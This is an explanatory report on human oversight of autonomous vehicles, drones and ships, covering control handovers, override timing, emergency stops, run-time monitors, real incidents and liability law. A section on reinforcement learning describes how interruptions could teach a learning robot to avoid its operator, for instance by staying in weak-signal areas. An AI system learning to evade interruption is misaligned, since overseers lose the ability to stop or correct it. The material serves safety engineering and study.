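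Leaving a margin between the thresholds for taking and returning control prevents much of the rapid switching back and forth. For example, the software might take over below 40 per cent and return control only above 60. A minimum time between switches, such as five seconds, also helps, but an emergency stop should always take effect immediately.

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, came up against excessive switching in practice. Their software compared a robot's speed with the speed that an ideal planner would expect, then smoothed the difference:

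Eₜ = 0.06 × eₜ + 0.94 × Eₜ₋₁

Here eₜ is the latest shortfall in speed and Eₜ is the smoothed shortfall. If Eₜ exceeded 0.07 metres a second, the software switched from manual to autonomous driving, or the reverse. The researchers had chosen these numbers to match the moments at which people switched in an earlier experiment. In a pilot test, the software still switched so often that they called it intrusive and impractical.

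They blamed oversensitivity, but the formula may cause another problem. Suppose the smoothed shortfall is 0.10 when control changes, and the new controller then drives perfectly. The value falls by only 6 per cent at each update, so it stays above 0.07 for five more updates. Software that checked it at every update could take control from a controller that was doing nothing wrong. A minimum time between switches would prevent this.

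The replacement used fuzzy logic, which sorts measurements into overlapping categories such as "medium" and "large". It switched control only if the shortfall was large and the robot was not reversing, because a reversing robot was probably already getting out of trouble.

### Blending two commands

Shared control lets the person and the machine steer together. The simplest version takes a weighted average of their commands:

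u = a × human command + (1 − a) × machine command

The command u sent to the vehicle blends the person's input with the machine's. A number a, from 0 to 1, sets the person's share: at 1 the person has full control, and at 0 the machine does. Blending works well when both inputs serve roughly the same goal, as when software steadies a pilot's shaky steering.

Taking a weighted average of the person's and the machine's steering commands can fail badly when there are two good ways round an obstacle. Suppose a post stands directly ahead, and the vehicle must turn at least 15 degrees either way to miss it. The person steers 20 degrees left and the machine 20 degrees right. If the person's command has weight a = 0.5, the average is zero and the vehicle drives into the post. With a = 0.7, it turns 8 degrees left and still hits. In this example, any value of a between 0.125 and 0.875 causes a collision,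 although both original commands were safe.

Gradually fading from one controller to the other can steer the vehicle into an obstacle that both would have avoided. If the person is turning left around it and the machine would turn right, the blended command passes through straight ahead during the handover. Both commands must go around the same side before the system blends them, or the system must check the blended command and reject it if it would cause a collision.

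Another solution is to let the person influence the plan, so that the vehicle still follows a single path. Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Sharing but Not Caring* with a simulated telepresence robot, which carries a camera around for a distant user. The robot's planner assigns a penalty to each point on its map and looks for the route with the lowest total. When the user pushes a joystick sideways, the software makes the penalty relatively low along a strip of ground on that side. It never reduces the penalty for a known obstacle, so the user cannot steer the route through one.

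An earlier version returned the robot to its own route as soon as the user stopped steering, and users described "fighting against the robot". The new version made the user's changes last longer. The researchers compared it with a button that switched between manual and autonomous driving, in two experiments with 20 people each and a one-second delay on the controls. Users had to steer the robot away from toxic pools that it could not detect.

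The two methods performed almost equally. Average times were 283 seconds with shared control and 287 with switching. When users also had to spot animals, the averages were 324 and 335 seconds. Workload did not differ significantly in either experiment, and 21 of the 40 people preferred switching. Some liked its simplicity and the feeling of control, while others found shared control easier with the delay. The researchers excluded 12 more people who could not finish without taking off the headset, so the results may not hold for users prone to motion sickness.

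### Who should start a switch

An operator can take or hand over control for reasons that the software cannot measure, such as wanting a closer look at something, but may be too busy to notice that the robot is stuck. Software can monitor progress continuously, but it may misclassify a deliberate detour as poor driving. If either can switch control, each can make switches that the other would miss, but their decisions can also conflict.

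Chiou and colleagues tested all three arrangements with 16 people, who drove a simulated robot through a maze and back. Artificial sensor noise disrupted the autonomous driving in one part of the maze. In another part, the driver had to compare pictures of rotated objects. Whenever the software switched control, an alarm sounded, a voice named the new mode and a notice appeared on the screen.

| Average per run | Person starts switches | Software starts switches | Either can |
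|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 419 s | 392 s | 374 s |
| Collisions | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Time to compare a set of pictures | 40 s | 33 s | 35 s |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 44 | 29 | 33 |
| Switches | 10.4 | 3.1 | 13.6 |

The differences in collisions were not significant, but the arrangements in which the software could switch control were faster and felt easier. The figures for person-started switching came from the same people seven months earlier, so practice may explain some of the improvement. When either the person or the software could switch, the software started only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches on average, and none for four people, so its switches alone can hardly explain the gain. Knowing that the software would step in may have helped, since one participant said that a neglected robot would "at least" do something meaningful.

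People also seem to switch more than they need to. Those who switched often when they alone were in control also switched often when the software could help, and frequent switching was not associated with better driving.

A second experiment used a real robot in a university building and tested every arrangement in the same period, in varying order. Twelve people searched offices for stuffed animals that stood for victims, and marked what they found on a floor plan. They took 366 seconds on average with direct control alone, 328 when they could switch to autonomous driving, and 350 when the software could also switch. Only the difference between 366 and 328 was statistically significant. Collisions were rare, and the numbers of collisions and floor plan mistakes did not differ significantly between arrangements.

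Here the person and the software came into conflict. Some people drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, or struggled through a gap beside a box that was not on the robot's map. The software detected slow progress or a departure from the expected route and switched to autonomous driving. It made 3.4 switches per run. People made about 11.7, compared with 9.1 when only they could switch. The extra switches are consistent with people taking control back.

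Runs in which the software switched control more often also took longer. The software was designed to switch when progress was slow, so the switches may not have caused the delay. Still, the experiment does not support letting software overrule an operator whose purpose it cannot detect. The software could instead propose a switch and wait for the operator's response, or leave the operator in control for a set time after a refusal.

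The software also did not check whether the person was ready to take over. It was designed on the assumption that the person was willing to take control and able to correct the problem, and its rules used only the robot's speed and progress. In principle, it could have switched control to someone who was busy comparing pictures.

### Interfaces for switching between many drones

With a fleet, the pilot also has to know which drone she is controlling. In FleetScape, a headset display that Xu and colleagues tested in 2026, the pilot can manually control only one drone at a time while the others continue by themselves. When she takes over a drone, a yellow marker appears on it in the three-dimensional model and on a flat map, and two other panels show "Manual". She can also draw a detour for a drone, which then resumes inspecting at the nearest surface.

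An early version centred, rotated and zoomed the model to follow whichever drone the pilot selected. This made it quicker to take control, but pilots said they lost sight of the wider mission. The final version moves the view more gently. One pilot described taking over only when the autopilot could not solve a problem, such as losing GPS. He would fly the drone to open space and then switch the automation back on.

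Pilots had trouble selecting moving drones in crowded parts of the model and had to find them on a text list instead. This slows a handover when a drone may need help quickly.

Xu and colleagues compared fleet sizes but did not compare FleetScape's way of switching control with any other. The pilots' comments suggest that the shared model helped them move between watching the fleet and flying one drone, but the test did not establish whether the markers reduce mode confusion. The simulation also left out the communication delays of real flights, which can make a display differ from the aircraft's actual state.

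## Making override and emergency stop reliable

Communication delays are only part of the time an override takes. All the steps, from sensing the danger to applying the brakes, must fit within the response window, which runs from the first sign that intervention is needed to the last moment it can still help.

### The time budget

Suppose a car under remote supervision is travelling at 15 metres a second (about 34 mph) when an obstacle appears 60 metres ahead. It can brake at 6 metres per second squared.

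stopping distance = speed² / (2 × braking) = 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 m

The car must start braking within the first 41.25 metres, which it covers in 2.75 seconds. Everything that happens before braking has to fit into that time. The delays in this table are illustrative.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The car's sensors pick up the obstacle and its computer encodes the picture | 0.20 s |
| The picture travels to the operator | 0.15 s |
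| The operator notices the obstacle and decides to stop | 2.00 s at most |
| The command travels back | 0.15 s |
| The car checks the command and the brakes take hold | 0.25 s |
| Total | 2.75 s |

Two seconds is too short for most people to respond. Even drivers in simulators, who could see the road around them, took 2.72 seconds on average. A remote operator who took that long would start braking only about 8 metres from the obstacle, and the car would hit it at about 25 mph.

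The same sum gives the distance at which a hazard must become visible:

distance needed = speed × total delay + stopping distance

If the operator needed ten seconds to understand the scene and decide, the total delay would be 10.75 seconds and the distance 180 metres. A perfect link would save only 4.5 metres of that. A bad link can do more harm. May Mobility's worst reported delay, half a second in both directions, would leave the operator in the table only 1.3 seconds. Designers should therefore plan for a slow network and a slow operator instead of using averages for both.

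Slowing down helps much more. At 5 metres a second, with the obstacle still 60 metres away, the operator would have almost 11 seconds.

The vehicle itself must handle any hazard that can appear too close for a person to intervene in time, such as a child stepping off a kerb, a gust near the ground or a car pulling out. A person's override is useful for problems that build up over tens of seconds or longer, such as a drone drifting towards an airport or a truck heading for a closed road. For a submersible 10 km away, the acoustic signal's round trip alone would take 13.3 seconds.

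Supervisors also have more time to intervene if they see the first sign of a problem earlier. Automation can hide a growing fault, as a Boeing 747's autopilot did over the Pacific, so Cowen and Williams want the display to show when software is compensating for a problem and how quickly the problem is growing. That could give the supervisor minutes of warning, far more time than a faster radio would save.

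### How often the whole chain works

An override that is fast enough can still fail if one of its parts fails. Suppose it depends on five parts: the camera, the connection to the operator, the operator, the return connection and the brakes. If each works 99 per cent of the time and they fail independently, the override works 0.99⁵ = 95.1 per cent of the time, so about one override in 20 would fail.

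A second channel helps, but how much depends on what the two have in common.

| Illustrative arrangement | Chance that an override works |
|---|---|
| One channel with five links | 95.1% |
| Two completely independent channels | 99.8% |
| Two channels that share a tenth of their failures | 99.3% |
| Two cameras and two connections each way, but one operator and one set of brakes | 97.9% |

Each of the two channels fails 4.9 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together 0.049² = 0.24 per cent of the time. If a tenth of each channel's failures affect both at once, the figure is 0.0049 + 0.0441² = 0.68 per cent, nearly three times as high. Such shared failures can happen when two radios use the same mast, battery or mobile network, or when a storm knocks out both.

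The last row describes a common mistake. A company that buys a second radio may believe it has duplicated the override, but both radios depend on the same operator and the same brakes.

Two copies of the same program are also a poor backup, because both contain the same mistakes. Grosvenor and colleagues note that engineers of digital controls for nuclear plants worry about such faults more than any other source of shared failures, and guard against them by using different designs.

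The IMO, the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a voluntary safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. It says designers should consider both single failures and foreseeable events that affect several systems at once. They should protect against these mainly with independent layers, including fallback states chosen in advance, and use more layers where the risk is higher. Shipping Telegraph (2026) reported that under the code, crews aboard or ashore are also expected to be able to override the ship's systems.

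### Stop circuits and heartbeats

The simplest stop system bypasses the vehicle's main computer, so it works even if the computer freezes. On many ground robots, pressing a red button opens a relay, which cuts power to the motors. The relay needs a small current to stay closed, so a cut wire also stops the robot. But someone has to be standing next to the robot to press the button.

A remote emergency stop can use a heartbeat, a short message that the operator's station sends at regular intervals. The vehicle keeps moving only while the messages keep arriving. For example, the station might send five a second, and the vehicle might begin to stop after missing three in a row. It would react about 0.6 seconds after the last message. At 15 metres a second, it would travel another 9 metres in that time.

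Reacting quickly also causes needless stops. If the link lost 1 per cent of messages at random, three in a row would go missing about once every 56 hours. If it lost 5 per cent, that would happen about twice an hour. Real radio links often lose messages in bursts, which makes long gaps more common than they would be with random loss. Waiting longer avoids most false stops but lets the vehicle travel further after a real failure.

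The heartbeat should come from the same software that handles the operator's commands. If a separate program sends it, a vehicle could keep receiving heartbeats from a station whose console has frozen, as the pilot's console did near Nogales. Even when the same software sends it, a heartbeat shows only that the station is working, and the operator may still be asleep.

### Genuine commands and accidental ones

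The vehicle needs to check that each command comes from someone authorized to send it. The station can include a counter that rises with every command, use a secret key to calculate a code from the message and counter, and send the code with them. The vehicle repeats the calculation and rejects the command if the codes differ. It also rejects any counter value it has already received, so an attacker cannot reuse a recorded command.

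This check can block an override, for example if the station's key has expired. Where stopping is safe, a vehicle could require weaker proof for a stop command than for a command to move, but an outsider might then halt a whole fleet.

Authentication does not catch commands sent by mistake from a genuine control station. The Pentagon's test office described one such mistake in a 2011 report on the Fire Scout, a US Navy robot helicopter. A software fault had made the space bar on the operators' keyboards work like the enter key. Aboard the USS Halyburton, an operator's headset cord touched the space bar and started the aircraft's self-destruct countdown, according to extracts from the report in UAS Vision. Breaking Defense (2011) reported that Navy officials rejected much of the test office's review, but the disputed findings it described were about late and incomplete missions.

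An unintended command to start can be as dangerous as a failure to stop. On 23 June 2025, during US Navy training, a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of a California harbour when the uncrewed boat's engine started. The uncrewed boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. Rescuers pulled the captain from the water, and he declined medical attention. A Navy spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* blamed an "inadvertent command" but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had caused it.

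The captain had almost no time to call for a remote stop. A better safeguard would be a switch on the towed boat that disconnects its engine and that no radio command can reverse. The crew would set it before attaching the tow rope.

The following month, two drone boats collided in another Navy test off California. One had stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software problem, the other struck its side and vaulted over its deck. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of the moving boat approaching at high speed.

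The video leaves little doubt about the collision, but there is less evidence about its cause. According to Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), one unnamed person told Reuters that both accidents combined software failures with human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and outside software directing them. The Navy and the two boat makers declined to comment. Whatever the cause, the collision shows that a stopped vehicle becomes an obstacle for the rest of its group, which may need a stop command too.

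### Ending a flight

Flight termination is the last resort for stopping an unmanned aircraft, because cutting the power is not a safe way to stop one. The termination system deliberately ends the flight, for example by shutting off the engine or opening a parachute, before the aircraft can reach people outside a safe area. Ideally this system has its own receiver, antenna and battery, so it still works when the main control system has failed.

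Termination may destroy the aircraft, so an accidental countdown is serious. Operators sometimes choose to lose an aircraft. In April 2012, a crew aboard the USS Simpson deliberately ditched a Fire Scout after problems recovering it, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office. Without a working termination system, the remaining options are worse. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) mentions a US Reaper over Afghanistan that stopped responding to its operators and did not follow its safety procedures. A crewed fighter shot it down before it could cross the border.

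### Following one command through a monitor

Run-time assurance covers hazards that leave no time for a person to press a stop button. It places a simple, verified monitor between a complex controller and the vehicle's motors. The complex controller normally drives, but if the vehicle gets close to a safety limit, the monitor switches control to a simpler backup that engineers have checked thoroughly. Grosvenor and colleagues trace the method to the Simplex architecture, which a 2001 paper described.

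Suppose a drone is inspecting a building under the control of a neural network. It is flying towards a wall at 12 metres a second, and ten times a second the network sends a command to hold that speed. The monitor intercepts each command and calculates whether the drone could still stop in time if it obeyed for another tenth of a second. The brakes take 0.2 seconds to act and then slow the drone at 4 metres per second squared. The designers want it to stop at least 5 metres from the wall.

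distance needed = 12 × (0.1 + 0.2) + 12² / (2 × 4) + 5 = 26.6 m

The monitor can stop the drone without anyone having to understand why the network is flying it at the wall. When the wall is 26.8 metres away, the monitor allows the network's command. A tenth of a second later, at 25.6 metres, it discards the network's next command and has the backup brake. The drone stops 5.2 metres from the wall.

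The monitor depends on accurate figures, so its calculation will be wrong if the distance sensor does not detect a glass wall or a tailwind weakens the braking. The backup must also have somewhere safe to go. A drone can hover in front of a wall, but an aeroplane has to turn or climb, so its monitor must act while there is still room to do so.

Grosvenor and colleagues object to relying on the network to report its own uncertainty, which might seem simpler, because a learned model can be wrong with high confidence in conditions absent from its training data. They develop and sell this kind of system, so they have an interest in the argument, but the point is sound, since a network that mistakes a wall for open sky may still report high confidence.

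### When the machine overrides the pilot

A monitor can check a person's flying in the same way, as the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) does on crewed F-16 and F-35 fighters. It uses GPS to locate the aircraft on a digital terrain map and projects its flight path. If a crash is imminent, the system pulls the aircraft up at the last instant, according to AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that helped develop it.

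Auto GCAS is especially valuable when the pilot cannot respond. Hard turns can make a fighter pilot lose consciousness, and Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a foreign trainee to whom this happened. In what appears to be the same flight, reported by Fighter Sweep, the instructor radioed the student to recover as the F-16 dived through 12,320 feet, and again two seconds later at 10,800 feet. During his third call, at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive. At that speed and angle, the aircraft was less than ten seconds from hitting the ground.

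The instructor noticed the danger in time and made the right decision. His override failed because it had to pass through an unconscious student.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives a later count of 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of fatal F-16 crashes in which the pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. This is a developer's estimate, and confirming it would require a list of the crashes that the system failed to prevent as well as a list of saves.

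Letting a ground collision avoidance system overrule a pilot is easier to defend than the takeovers in Chiou and colleagues' robot experiment, where software took control from people who had slowed down on purpose. Pilots often fly low on purpose but almost never intend to hit the ground. Air Combat Command lists a design rule that the system should activate only when it has to, so that it does not interrupt a pilot who is flying low but safely. The hazard is also easy to define and measure. Bad driving is hard to define and measure, so a monitor that could overrule an operator for it would often be wrong.

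### Lost link and the runaway Fire Scout

A vehicle that loses its link follows a procedure its operators chose beforehand. An unmanned aircraft typically waits a short time in case the link returns, flies to a holding point, and then goes home or lands. In a US Air Force document, the small Shadow drone flies to a "Lost-Link Holding and Ditch Point", so that if it runs out of fuel before regaining contact, it should come down in a preselected place.

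On 2 August 2010, a Fire Scout unmanned helicopter took off from Patuxent River in Maryland on a test flight. About 75 minutes later, its operators lost contact with it. It should have returned to base but flew north-northwest, according to the Navy statement in FlightGlobal (2010). It travelled about 23 miles and entered the restricted airspace around Washington, coming within about 40 miles of the city. The operators moved to a second ground station, regained the link and landed the helicopter at a nearby airfield.

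The Navy blamed a "software anomaly". The Register, citing Aviation Week, reported that a command seems to have reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its lost-link routine. The helicopter then abandoned the routine and kept going.

A simple design mistake could produce this behaviour. The software might treat any incoming command as proof that the link has returned, and cancel the trip home without restarting the timer. If no more messages arrived, the aircraft would have no operator and no instruction to return. A safer rule would cancel the trip home only after several seconds of steady contact in both directions, and would restart the timer each time it did so.

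Several safeguards did work. The second station gave the operators another way to reach the aircraft. The aircraft's transponder signalled the loss of communications to air traffic controllers, and the Navy kept the FAA informed. The Navy restricted Fire Scout flights while it corrected the software.

### When the fallback adds harm

Unlike the Fire Scout, which failed to follow its programmed fallback, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco followed its own on 2 October 2023 and made a pedestrian's injuries much worse. Koopman (2024) pieced together the sequence in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, using a two-part report commissioned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors.

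A human driver in the next lane hit the pedestrian first, and the impact threw her in front of the Cruise car. She entered its lane 0.78 seconds before it struck her, which was too little time for any remote operator to act. The car could have avoided her by braking at once, but it sent the brake command about half a second later.

The car ran over her and stopped with her underneath. It moved off again a twentieth of a second later because its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact and was pulling over to reach its fallback state. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, and stopped only because the software treated its slipping wheels as a fault in the car's movement. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

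The engineering consultancy Exponent, which wrote the technical part of the report, found three errors behind the car's decision to move. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and incorrectly estimated its own position, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was already pulling over. They could see and hear the collision, but a veto would have had to reach the car in the twentieth of a second before it moved. They had some influence later, when emergency workers contacted them through the car and asked them to keep it still.

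Koopman objects to the industry's term for a fallback state, "minimal risk condition", because it overstates the safety of that state. The term means only a stable stop that is supposed to reduce the risk of a crash. Getting out of traffic usually reduces risk, but when a person was under the car, staying still was safer, and the software could not reliably tell the two situations apart.

He recommends that a car wait briefly after a collision for a remote assistant to approve its next movement. A 30-second wait does little harm in most crashes. However, a stationary car blocks traffic, for which robotaxi companies had faced heavy criticism, and it may be on fire or in the path of a truck. The car could have an exception for a measured danger such as a battery fire, provided its sensors show that nobody is underneath.

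Koopman also thinks a safety driver in the car would have prevented the dragging and might have slowed down before the first impact. This seems likely, since Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have known something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

### Learning controllers and the stop button

Some controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, in which the software tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results, and adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward. Frequent interruptions can distort what it learns.

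Suppose a delivery robot can cross a plaza or take a longer street. An uninterrupted crossing earns a reward of 10, and the street earns 8. An operator stops 40 per cent of the crossings, sending the robot back for a reward of 2. The plaza then averages 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, so the robot learns to take the street. This may be harmless, but the same process could teach a robot to stay in places where its operator's signal is weak.

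Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They asked when a learner would end up behaving as if nobody were ever going to interrupt it. The answer depends on how the learner updates its estimates. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ in one term:

Q-learning: new target = reward + discounted value of the best next action

Sarsa: new target = reward + discounted value of the next action actually taken

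The plaza example ignores the discount, which makes later rewards count for slightly less. When the operator turns the robot back, Sarsa counts the low value of turning back against the decision to enter the plaza. Q-learning uses the value of carrying on because that was the best action available, so the plaza keeps its value of 10. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense, and that a small change gives Sarsa the same property.

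The proof applies only to long-run behavior. It assumes a limited number of situations that the learner can tell apart, and that the learner keeps trying every action in each of them. The operator must also let some crossings go ahead, or the robot would never learn what they are worth. A car that sees the street through imperfect sensors and learns with a large neural network does not meet these conditions.

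Removing the bias also keeps the robot from learning from interruptions. If the operator stopped it because the plaza was full of children, the robot will keep going back unless the designers add that danger to its rewards or rules. The theorem also doesn't help a stop command reach the robot. It makes the robot indifferent to interruption, so the robot would not try to avoid its operator, but it might still take a useful shortcut through a radio dead zone.

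The result matters mainly for vehicles that people interrupt while the software is learning. If engineers freeze the software before putting it into service, it cannot learn to avoid its operators while in use, although interruptions during training may already have affected it.

### Testing an override

Engineers learn more about an emergency stop by injecting faults while the vehicle is moving, first in simulation and then on a closed site, than by pressing the stop button on a parked vehicle, which tests very little.

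| Injected fault | What should happen | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the link in the middle of a manoeuvre | The vehicle enters its fallback state | Time and distance until it gets there |
| Deliver a single command as the lost-link routine begins | The routine continues unless steady contact returns | Whether the vehicle is ever left without a plan |
| Freeze the operator's console | The heartbeat stops and the vehicle reacts | Time from the freeze to the reaction |
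| Give the monitor a false distance reading | Another sensor exposes the disagreement | Closest distance to the obstacle |
| Send a start command during a tow | The engine stays off | Whether any command gets round the lock |

The second test would have been the most useful for the Fire Scout. Testers need to repeat it with the command arriving at many slightly different moments, because the fault may appear only if it arrives within a particular fraction of a second.

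Testers should measure stopping time from when the hazard appears until the vehicle is still. A manufacturer that starts timing when the vehicle receives the command leaves out the operator's reaction time and most of the communication delay. The slowest results matter more than the average, so tests should include a loaded vehicle, a wet road and a congested network.

A short run of successful tests is weak evidence that an override is reliable. An override that fails 1 per cent of the time would still pass 20 tests in a row about 82 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, a team needs 299 independent tests without a failure. A team can easily run that many automated tests but not that many with a real operator, so the reliability of the human part of the chain is usually the least certain.

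Drills, especially unannounced ones, can reduce that uncertainty. An operator who knows a test is coming will watch for it and respond at close to her best speed. A surprise drill on a simulator or closed course comes closer to measuring her ordinary performance. A surprise drill on live vehicles is riskier because, as Bainbridge warned, a fake emergency can distract people from a real one.

Drills should also cover what staff do after the vehicle stops. Cruise had a written plan for responding to crashes, but its staff did not follow it because they found it "too manually intensive". The remote centre's staff knew that someone was hurt, yet a bystander made the emergency call. Koopman recommends that staff practise regularly and that remote staff call emergency services whenever they suspect an injury.

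Official checks of these arrangements are still limited. Under the IMO's voluntary code, an autonomous ship should undergo complete testing of its functions and its connection to any remote control centre before certification, with further surveys every year. Major software changes can require another survey.

The US Coast Guard's *Oversight of Unmanned, Autonomous and Remote-Control Operations* (2026) suggests that port officials ask operators how they would intervene, what happens if communications fail, and what backup systems they have. The guidance is not binding and excludes government vessels such as the Navy's drone boats.

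## Who is legally responsible

The Coast Guard's guidance gives port officials useful questions to ask about a crewless ship, but binding law determines who pays if the ship hits a pier. Under that law, regulators decide before any accident who needs a licence, who must supervise the vehicle and who must show that it is safe. After an accident, courts and insurers decide who compensates the victim, prosecutors consider whether anyone committed a crime, and regulators may withdraw a licence.

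Legal responsibility can fall on different people. After the Tempe crash, Uber settled with the victim's family, but only the safety driver faced a criminal charge. Recent road laws move more responsibility to companies, and proposed American drone rules would do the same. The new shipping code keeps one named person in charge, while the Pentagon divides responsibility among senior officials, commanders and operators.

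### Roads in Great Britain

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which covers England, Wales and Scotland, a car passes the "self-driving test" only if it can travel safely and legally while its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to step in immediately. A car that relies on someone to watch the road fails the test, and its driver remains liable in the same way as the driver of an ordinary car.

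Every car that passes the test must have an authorised self-driving entity, normally the manufacturer or the software developer. This company must be reputable and financially sound, and must make sure the car still passes after each software change. The government must publish safety principles that aim for driving at least as safe as that of careful and competent human drivers.

Some of these cars will need a user-in-charge, a person who is in a position to use the controls but is not driving. While the car drives itself, prosecutors cannot charge this person with an offence arising from how it drives. The user-in-charge must still be qualified and fit to drive, because the car may signal them to take over. The car must make that signal noticeable, allow enough time for a response, and deal safely with a user who does not respond.

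The user's immunity ends when the time to respond runs out, whether or not they have taken the wheel. Regulators set the length of that period. Takeover times varied widely in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator study, so a short period would expose many ordinary people to prosecution.

A robotaxi has no user-in-charge, so it needs a licensed operator. The operator, not the passengers, must detect and respond to problems during the journey. One company may be both the operator and the authorised entity, but the two roles have different duties. The regulator would look first at the authorised entity if a robotaxi misread a red light, and at the operator if hundreds of cars blocked the streets because too few agents were on duty, as in San Francisco. The Act sets no limit on the number of cars per agent and leaves such details to regulations and licence conditions.

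Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays for harm that an insured car causes while driving itself, so an injured person does not have to find out which company made the mistake. The insurer can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible. That technical dispute is between companies that can afford experts, and the victim does not have to wait for it to end.

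The regulator can fine the authorised entity or the operator, order it to put things right, or suspend its authorisation or licence. Separate inspectors will investigate incidents to prevent similar ones, without assigning blame. A company commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds safety information it should have disclosed, and the penalties are heavier if death or serious injury follows.

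This offence targets conduct like Cruise's after its robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The company sent US federal regulators a crash report that left out the dragging. In November 2024 it admitted filing a false report to influence the investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

The Act also makes it an offence to market a car in a way that could confuse people about whether it drives itself. Waymo has asked California's regulator for similar limits. Much of the British scheme depends on detailed regulations, and in June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. The Act states clearly who has which duties, but no court has tested those provisions yet.

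### Germany's technical supervisor

Since July 2021, German law has allowed driverless vehicles to run in approved operating areas, provided each vehicle has a technical supervisor. The supervisor must be a human being rather than a company, and can remotely switch off the driverless system and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously.

A vehicle that cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule must put itself in a safe state, propose a manoeuvre, and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. For example, a broken-down van may block the lane so that the only way past is over a solid white line. The supervisor is in the loop because the vehicle waits for approval, but the vehicle must not carry out an approved manoeuvre that would endanger people. The supervisor must also respond to warnings about the vehicle's condition, switch the system off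 when necessary, and contact the passengers after an emergency stop.

This closely resembles the remote assistance that Motional described to Senator Markey. The main difference is that German law makes these tasks a named person's duty, whereas an American company largely decides how to organise them. The vehicle's keeper, meaning the person or company that runs the vehicle for their own benefit, must maintain it and make sure someone performs the supervisor's tasks. The manufacturer must assess the risks, protect the vehicle against hacking and show that its radio connection is secure enough.

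After an accident, the keeper is liable for injuries without proof of fault. When the autonomous system was driving, the keeper's liability is limited to €10 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property damage, twice the usual amounts. The keeper must also buy insurance that covers the technical supervisor. A victim can sue the supervisor personally, but would have to prove that the supervisor was careless.

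In a German version of the Austin school bus incident, a supervisor might wrongly tell a car that a bus was not loading children. If the car then hit a child, the keeper's insurer would have to pay even if the mistake was understandable, and a prosecutor could still investigate the supervisor for negligently causing an injury. Germany and Britain thus both give the victim a simple route to compensation. Germany makes it easier to identify the individual whose decision mattered, but an individual is also easier to prosecute than a company that gave her a poor picture and too little time.

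Since July 2026, police in California who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to issue a notice to its manufacturer. This lets them act when there is no driver to ticket, but the notice does not determine who pays after a crash.

### International vehicle rules

National laws have to fit with older treaties written for human drivers. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. An amendment that took effect in July 2022 treats this requirement as met while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with national law. Each country still decides who is liable.

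The United Nations also hosts technical rules that let a manufacturer get a vehicle approved once and sell it in many countries. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads such as motorways, with a driver ready to take over. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the system normally has to wait at least ten seconds before starting an emergency manoeuvre. In simulators, most drivers touched the controls in less than ten seconds, but some needed far longer to steady the car.

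A broader regulation would cover vehicles that drive themselves without a standby driver. The UN's working party on automated vehicles approved a draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which was due to vote in June. The regulation would require manufacturers to present a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough, and to monitor and report the vehicle's performance on the road.

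Countries have six months to object after the UN notifies them of a new regulation, so this one could not take effect before about January 2027, even on the planned schedule. It would mainly impose duties on manufacturers, both before and after sale. Victims would still depend on national law for compensation.

### From the remote pilot to the drone company

US drone law has so far made one person directly responsible for each flight. Under Part 107, the FAA's 2016 rule for small commercial drones, that person is the remote pilot in command, who also has final authority over the flight. The pilot must be able to direct the drone, keep it in sight and fly only one at a time, unless the FAA waives those limits. The pilot must also report an accident within ten days if it causes a serious injury or more than $500 of damage to someone else's property.

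Holding the pilot responsible works much better for a person photographing a roof than for delivery companies such as Wing or Zipline. When software plans hundreds of flights, the pilot on duty may have had no part in choosing the route, maintaining the aircraft or testing the latest update. The proposed Part 108, which the FAA published in August 2025 for flights beyond the pilot's sight, therefore gives most duties to the operating organisation. According to National Law Review's *Drone Farms and Sky Rights*, these include safety management, maintenance and procedures for overseeing flights.

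Under the proposed FAA rule, the company would appoint an operations supervisor to answer for the whole operation and flight coordinators to oversee the aircraft. Neither role would require a pilot's certificate. Smaller operations could apply for a permit, while larger or riskier ones would need a certificate and face closer FAA oversight. A separate proposed rule would regulate companies that supply traffic data to keep drones apart, so investigators could also question those companies after a collision.

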